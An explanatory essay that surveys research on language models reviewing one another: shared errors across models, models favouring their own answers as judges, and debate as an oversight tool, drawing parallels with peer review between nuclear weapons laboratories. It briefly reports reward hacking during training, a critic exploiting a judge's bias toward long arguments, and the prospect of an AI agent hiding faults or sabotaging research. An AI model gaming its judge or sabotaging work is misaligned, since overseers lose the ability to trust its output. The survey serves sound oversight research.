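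In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers and found that all of them failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems. That is 5.2 percent, about twice the share expected from the correlations between pairs of models. No reviewer chosen from that group would have helped on those problems, much as Livermore could not have caught the error about ageing that it shared with Los Alamos. Some of these shared failures may be due to mistakes in the answer key, though, since a wrong key makes every accurate model look wrong.

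### A copy or a different model?

The most direct comparison is by Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 models on nine kinds of task. They had models judge their own answers, answers from other models in the same family, and answers from other families. They then calculated how much accuracy would improve if a user kept only the answers that the reviewer accepted:

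gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. A reviewer from another model family accepts 50 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones, so 83 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 23 percentage points. A copy of the original model accepts 58 of the right answers and 35 of the wrong ones, a gain of only about 2 points, even though it rejects fewer right answers.

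Lu and colleagues found that reviewers from other model families gave the largest gains and that models checking their own answers gave the smallest. Training models to reason at length made them better at reviewing answers from other families but worse at reviewing their own. One reason may be that these models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 models did so in 96 percent of their answers, which left little for another check to find. The National Academies committee suspected that weapon designers similarly catch many of their own mistakes before the reviewers arrive.

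Reviewers were also more likely to accept a wrong answer from a model whose solutions resembled their own. This supports choosing a reviewer that solves problems differently, but models from different families can still have the same developer. Lu and colleagues counted Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, although Alibaba made both.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested the same idea on medical images. Six models each judged wrong answers from all six, without being told which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each reviewer was and how convincing each model's errors were, the researchers found that every model was more likely to accept its own errors, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times higher. With the smallest of these effects, a reviewer that accepts 60 percent of another model's wrong answers would accept about 78 percent of its own.

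When the models solved the problem again without seeing the wrong answer, they still made the same error or a compatible one 79 percent of the time. The researchers also let models use their own verdicts as feedback over five rounds. On each of the five sets of images, the models corrected fewer than 6 percent of the answers that were initially wrong.

The results for code and documents are less clear. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 30 pieces of code and text and plant five errors in each. GPT-5.4, two Gemini models and a new session of Claude then each reviewed the work. On a score that combines errors found with false alarms, GPT-5.4 got 32 and Claude got 29, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The cheaper Gemini model scored below Claude.

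Adding a second review made the advantage of a different model clearer. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two reviews by Claude found 64. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so GPT-5.4 may have helped because it was a better reviewer rather than because it was a different model. The mixed pair also included Claude's best run, which found 56 errors, while Claude's other two runs found 37 and 29. Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against its original output either.

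Even the mixed pair missed 65 errors, compared with about 54 if the two reviewers' misses had been unrelated. Claude did best on code, but every reviewer from another company did better than it on documents. The outside reviewers also raised some false alarms because of gaps in their knowledge, most often by claiming that a real software tool or feature did not exist.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the strongest reason to doubt that using a reviewer from a different model family is enough to avoid shared errors. The researchers gave 15 models the same true and false statements and used the models' internal activity to infer which ones each model treated as true. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but reduced the share of false statements that both models accepted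 only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent. With another method of inferring what the models treated as true, that share rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The chance that both reviewers miss a fault depends on their accuracy as well as on the correlation between their errors, as it did for the two teams that reassessed the W76. In Gorbett and colleagues' tests, the share of false statements that both models accepted ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, depending on the pair. Choosing two accurate models therefore mattered more than choosing models from two different families.

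These results are compatible with Lu's, because Lu's reviewers sometimes judged their own work and no model in Gorbett's study did. The main benefit of using a different model as the reviewer may be avoiding a model's leniency toward its own errors. Two different models can still make many of the same mistakes when they judge work that neither produced.

### Models that favor their own answers

Leniency also affects how models rank good answers. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight models ranked their own and one another's answers to medical questions. On average, each placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other judges did. Even models with some of the weakest answers favored their own.

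A judge needs to be compared with other judges because its preference for its own answers is not always a bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that earlier studies often confused favoritism with quality. A strong model that always chooses its own answer over a much weaker model's may be right every time.

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favored their own answers even when grading against specific written criteria, and that the bias was stronger when a judge correctly identified an answer as its own. Judges can also favor related models, so excluding a judge's own answers is not enough. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found a preference within the family in nine of 12 comparisons between different Qwen-based models.

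Goel and colleagues found the same effect among models that merely make similar mistakes. A large Qwen model judged 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers to be correct, and 67 percent of a large Llama model's. But the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test, scoring 51 percent to the small Qwen model's 41. All nine judges in the study gave higher scores to models more like themselves, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. A laboratory might review a design leniently to protect its funding, but a model can show this bias without any such motive.

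### What debate adds

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether opposing goals can make up for shared training. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued about unfamiliar technologies, and people chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading the debate. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent, which is still only a little better than guessing. A single advocate for one answer did not improve accuracy.

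Debate helped AI judges less reliably. In one version of the experiment, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85 to 90 percent, but Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85 to 79 percent. That drop may have been due to chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied when debate helps an AI judge. One copy of a strong model proposed an answer to a coding or logic problem, another copy criticized it, and a weaker model judged the result. Debate helped in three of five pairings, mostly because the judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds added nothing measurable. Five pairings are too few to establish a general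 rule, but the conditions resemble those for a useful review between laboratories, where the director must be able to evaluate the objections raised.

Debate can also help during training. Developers sometimes train a model on scores from another model, the judge, and the model in training may learn to produce wrong answers that get high scores. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) added a critic that earned a reward when the judge rejected an answer. The judge stayed reliable for longer, and the trained model's best accuracy on mathematics problems was 74.7 percent, compared with 72.6 percent without the critic.

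The critic had an incentive to raise false alarms, much as Livermore did when it reviewed the W88. In early trials its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favored long arguments. Kenton and colleagues fixed this by limiting critiques to 150 words. The limit also left the critic less room to explain a complicated error.

In all these experiments, the two sides were copies of one model. The results show that opposing goals can make a copy a more useful reviewer, but not whether a critic from another developer would be better still. If a model has learned something false, both copies may share the error, and neither would point it out.

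### What takes the place of a nuclear test

Researchers could measure most of these errors because they already had an answer key. Kenton and colleagues chose mathematics for this reason and kept the correct answers out of debate training. Outside an experiment, people need a reviewer most when there is no answer key. For some kinds of work, however, something other than a reviewer's opinion can settle a dispute:

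| Work under review | What can settle a dispute | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | A proof checker, which tests each formal step against the rules of logic | Whether the formal statement means what people intended |
| Computer program | Running it on test cases | How it behaves in cases nobody tested |
| Forecast | The event itself | Whether to trust the forecast beforehand |
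| Judgment about safety or intention | Often nothing decisive | Whether reviewers who agree are right |

With a proof checker, it hardly matters whether the reviewer is a copy of the model under review or a rival, because neither can get an invalid proof accepted. Program tests are more like nuclear tests, which showed that a warhead worked under particular conditions but could miss a failure in the cold. Events show conclusively whether a forecast was right, but too late for anyone who had to act on it. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors usually have a correlation of 0.1 to 0.3.

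Lu and colleagues found that review helped most with logic puzzles and mathematics. A model can check a completed Sudoku against the rules without knowing how to solve it, but it can check a fact from memory only if it knows the fact. Gorbett and colleagues found that asking a model about a statement and its opposite separately can partly substitute for an answer key. A model that accepts both "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72" must be wrong about one of them. This method misses any model that consistently gets the comparison backwards.

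Disagreements about intention are harder to settle. Suppose one model reports that an AI agent deliberately hid a fault in a program, and another calls it an honest mistake. Running the program can show that the fault exists, but not why the agent put it there. Anthropic's AuditBench can help, but it measures only how well reviewers find the kinds of hidden behavior that researchers thought to plant.

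Debate does not remove this difficulty. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate to keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its work. The agent must be good at debate, and that skill must imply that it is mostly honest. It must also stay honest once deployed, and the work must be able to tolerate some errors. A developer can measure the agent's debating skill fairly directly, but has no answer key to check its honesty against. Elasky and colleagues tested debate only on problems that a program could check, and left open whether it would work on others.
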